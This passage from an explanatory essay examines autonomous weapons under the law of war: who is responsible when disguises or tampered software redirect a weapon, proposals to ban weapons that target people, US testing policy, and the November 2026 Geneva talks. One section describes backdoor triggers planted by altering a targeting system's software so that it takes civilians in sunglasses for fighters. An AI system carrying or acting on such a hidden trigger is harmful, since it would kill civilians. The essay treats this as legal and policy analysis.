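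The side under attack has duties too, because Article 58 requires each party, as far as feasible, to keep military targets away from densely populated areas and to protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Fighters who hide in a crowd make false alarms more likely, but the attacker still has a duty to spare the crowd.

### When a disguise puts someone else in danger

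A countermeasure can send a weapon towards another person. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2024, Jonathan Kwik considers who is responsible when this happens. Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, calls countermeasures against AI "adversarials", a term that covers tampering with a system's training as well as wearing a deceptive pattern.

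The law usually treats whoever fires a weapon as the attacker, so the duties in Article 57 fall on that person. If an opponent's trick makes the weapon hit a bus instead of a tank, it is less clear who attacked the bus. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so even a defensive trick could count as an attack. Whoever used it would then owe the bus passengers the same precautions as any other attacker.

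Kwik proposes to settle this by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. According to the Asser Institute's summary of his argument, the answer determines both whether the countermeasure is an attack and whether responsibility stays with the weapon's user or passes to whoever created the countermeasure. The sunglasses in his title are an example of a trigger, a sign that makes a system behave differently after someone has tampered with it. A trigger could also be an arrangement of pixels.

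These invented cases show how his test might work.

| Countermeasure | Foreseeable result | Likely answer under Kwik's test |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier in an empty field wears a pattern that hides him from the weapon | The weapon flies on and attacks nobody | Not an attack by the soldier |
| A soldier wears the pattern in a market, knowing that the weapon will strike the next-best match | Someone else in the market dies | Probably an attack by the soldier |
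| Saboteurs alter the software so that it takes anyone in sunglasses for a fighter | Civilians in sunglasses die | An attack by the saboteurs |

The test is useful because it distinguishes between hiding from a weapon and redirecting it. Without a rule like this, the saboteurs in the last case could use an enemy's drones to kill civilians and leave the enemy with all the blame.

*When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, a Lieber Institute response to Kwik's project, is more reluctant to shift responsibility to the defender. It argues that merely deflecting a weapon, without directing it at another target, is hard to describe as an attack, and that the state that fired would remain the violent actor. It accepts that attacker and victim will be difficult to tell apart in many cases in between.

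The market case is the hardest of the three because it depends on what the soldier knows. Soldiers seldom know which detector an enemy weapon uses, let alone what the weapon will do after rejecting them as a target. Even the designers of patterned clothes can't reliably predict their effect on an unfamiliar detector. A soldier who simply puts on a patterned jacket could therefore rarely foresee harm to a bystander.

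The weapon's user can better foresee trouble, since every army knows that its enemies use camouflage. In the invented town, the operators lowered the threshold after the fighters disguised themselves. The fighters might have guessed that this would happen, but the operators chose to do it and could have stopped using the weapon instead. Blaming lawful camouflage for the 59 extra civilians would stretch the idea of foreseeable harm too far.

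### Prohibiting weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC repeated this call in November 2026, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

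The best argument for treating people differently from objects comes from the law. A tank is a military object wherever it goes, so correctly identifying one mostly settles whether it is a lawful target. Correctly identifying a person settles very little, because whether someone may be attacked depends on whether they belong to an armed force, how they are behaving, and whether they are surrendering or wounded. A camera may show none of these clearly, and training the software on more pictures won't help when the facts aren't visible.

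The person who activates such a weapon also may not know whom it will strike, or when and where. In that case, nobody can apply the rule on doubt to the actual victim. The operators can only accept an error rate in advance, and disguises or unfamiliar clothes can raise that rate after the launch. With a rule against targeting people with such weapons, commanders would not have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, a decision they might get badly wrong under pressure.

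The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is less clear in practice. A weapon programmed to attack motorcycles kills riders, some of whom are civilians. Even a tank may have civilians beside it or a crew that is trying to surrender, so the ICRC also wants restrictions on weapons aimed at objects. These could include limits on the area and duration of an attack, and on using the weapons where civilians are present.

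### Relying on existing law and testing

Opponents of a new treaty reply that the law already forbids the dangerous uses. An attacker must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military target, whatever its technology. A commander who released the invented weapon in the town would break that rule, but the same weapon might be lawful on a front line that civilians had left. A ban on the whole category would forbid both uses.

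They can also point out that it is hard to define what to ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, says that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban, because a software update could turn a drone that needs a human's approval into one that doesn't. States that complied might then face enemies that had secretly broken the ban.

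On this view, good testing protects civilians better than a new treaty would. The most detailed public policy of this kind is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires them to verify the software and test the weapons under realistic conditions, including an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures.

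The directive thus covers disguises. Its 2012 version already listed decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also defined an "unintended engagement" as one that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version repeats the list, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate because it relies on managing such risks instead of prohibiting the weapons.

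Testing against countermeasures only helps if the testers think of the right ones, and the Marines in the Squad X test quickly found tricks the engineers had not prepared for. A fair test would let an independent team see the weapon and spend weeks inventing disguises. It would also count how many civilians the weapon flagged, including civilians dressed in ways the developers had not expected.

Some failures would remain even after such a test. Arthur Holland Michel explains why in *Known Unknowns* (2021), a study of data problems in military autonomous systems for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A system can fail because the data it receives in use is incomplete, of poor quality, false, or different from the data its developers used. War makes all of these problems likely. Smoke hides part of a body, dirt blurs a lens, an enemy plants decoys, and refugees arrive carrying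 loads that change their outlines. Developers can be sure that some such failures will happen, but they can't predict when or in what form.

This resembles the distribution shift that may explain why some cars' automatic brakes fail to stop for people in reflective clothing. Carmakers can repeat a track test with the same dummy and clothes, and insurers can later count crashes, but armies have far fewer opportunities to check. After a strike, the people who could say whether the target was a civilian may be dead or behind enemy lines, so an army can record a false alarm as a success.

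### A directive under revision

American policy is also changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against rewriting the directive hastily. He credits the existing version with ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate only within a defined area and can be stopped. He worries that a new version could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' use of their own judgement. The limit on area may be the most valuable of these safeguards for civilians, since the hypothetical weapon's 2% false alarm rate was far more dangerous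 in the town than at the front.

CSIS argues for widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even if a separate drone or missile delivers the explosive. That software can produce a false alarm long before the drone or missile is launched. If an operator then approves a name or location on a list without being able to check it, the error remains even though a human technically made the decision.

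The Pentagon changed its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. The doctrine now envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Bloomberg found this in a document that the military has not released, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document also suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, while acknowledging "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The official was describing current systems, so this can be consistent with the doctrine's plans for future ones.

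Human Rights Watch (2026) contends that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed the requirement for human judgement, although the directive that contains the requirement had not been replaced at that point.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

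Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The survey covered the 2021 principles for AI in general and did not check compliance with Directive 3000.09. Even so, the answers about monitoring are worrying for anyone who relies on testing. Disguises and civilian clothing change after a weapon enters service, and without monitoring, nobody will notice if its false alarm rate rises.

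### Machines compared with soldiers

Some people expect autonomous weapons to spare more civilians than soldiers do, as the American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s. A soldier who sees someone reach into a coat may have a second to decide whether to shoot, and a mistake could get the soldier killed. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait. It also doesn't get angry, tired or vengeful. Arkin cites a 2006 survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the US soldiers and Marines agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect.

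On this view, the machine should be compared with how people actually behave. If frightened soldiers in the invented town wrongly took 5% of the civilians for fighters, they would endanger about 50 people, while the machine would endanger 20. Prohibiting the machine would then lead to more civilian deaths.

Disguises weaken the argument because they affect machines and people differently. A patterned shirt that hides a fighter from software is obvious to a soldier, who has no reason to become less careful about everyone else. With its threshold lowered, the machine in the example flags 79 civilians and does worse than the frightened soldiers. Also, if a kind of headscarf or farm tool causes a false alarm in one drone, it will probably cause one in every drone with that software, whereas soldiers differ from one another and can learn from a comrade's error the same day.

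The attacks around Kherson support Arkin in one respect. The operators had a clear picture, and software that blocked attacks on civilians might have saved some of the victims. But commanders who tolerate such attacks would also control the software's settings, and nothing would force them to turn the block on.

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of soldiers and targeting software on the same scenes. Such a comparison would need to include civilians carrying tools, wounded and surrendering fighters, children, and fighters in disguises that the developers hadn't seen. The conditions would also have to be fair to the soldiers, since someone watching a screen in safety has more time to decide than someone at a checkpoint.

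If machines do prove better at recognizing civilians, armies could use them only to block attacks, while a human chooses the target. Requiring the human and the software to agree will miss more fighters but attack fewer civilians, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues' street tests showed the same trade-off when a colour and a thermal detector had to agree. It would be dangerous in a car, which may hit a person it fails to detect, but it is acceptable in a weapon, which would not fire.

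### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the December 2021 review conference ended without progress after the United States, Japan and others opposed moves towards binding rules.

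The next review conference, in November 2026, could draw on the final report of a group of government experts. The group had spent three years on the subject and adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether they would be legally binding. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

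Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua. It took this position even though autonomous weapons could be useful to it in its current war.

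The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, the experts will draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the 100 or so in Geneva, partly because the General Assembly has more members and because a state can support an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

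The United States plans to move faster than the talks in Geneva, where the experts have until 2028. Its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring together the military's drone programmes, should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a leaked memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

According to the Greek site InfoCom, some observers and former officers think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere if the consensus rule blocks them again. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's prohibition on targeting people, because its supporters would not need the consent of states that oppose the prohibition. But the treaty would not bind those states, which include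 some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.
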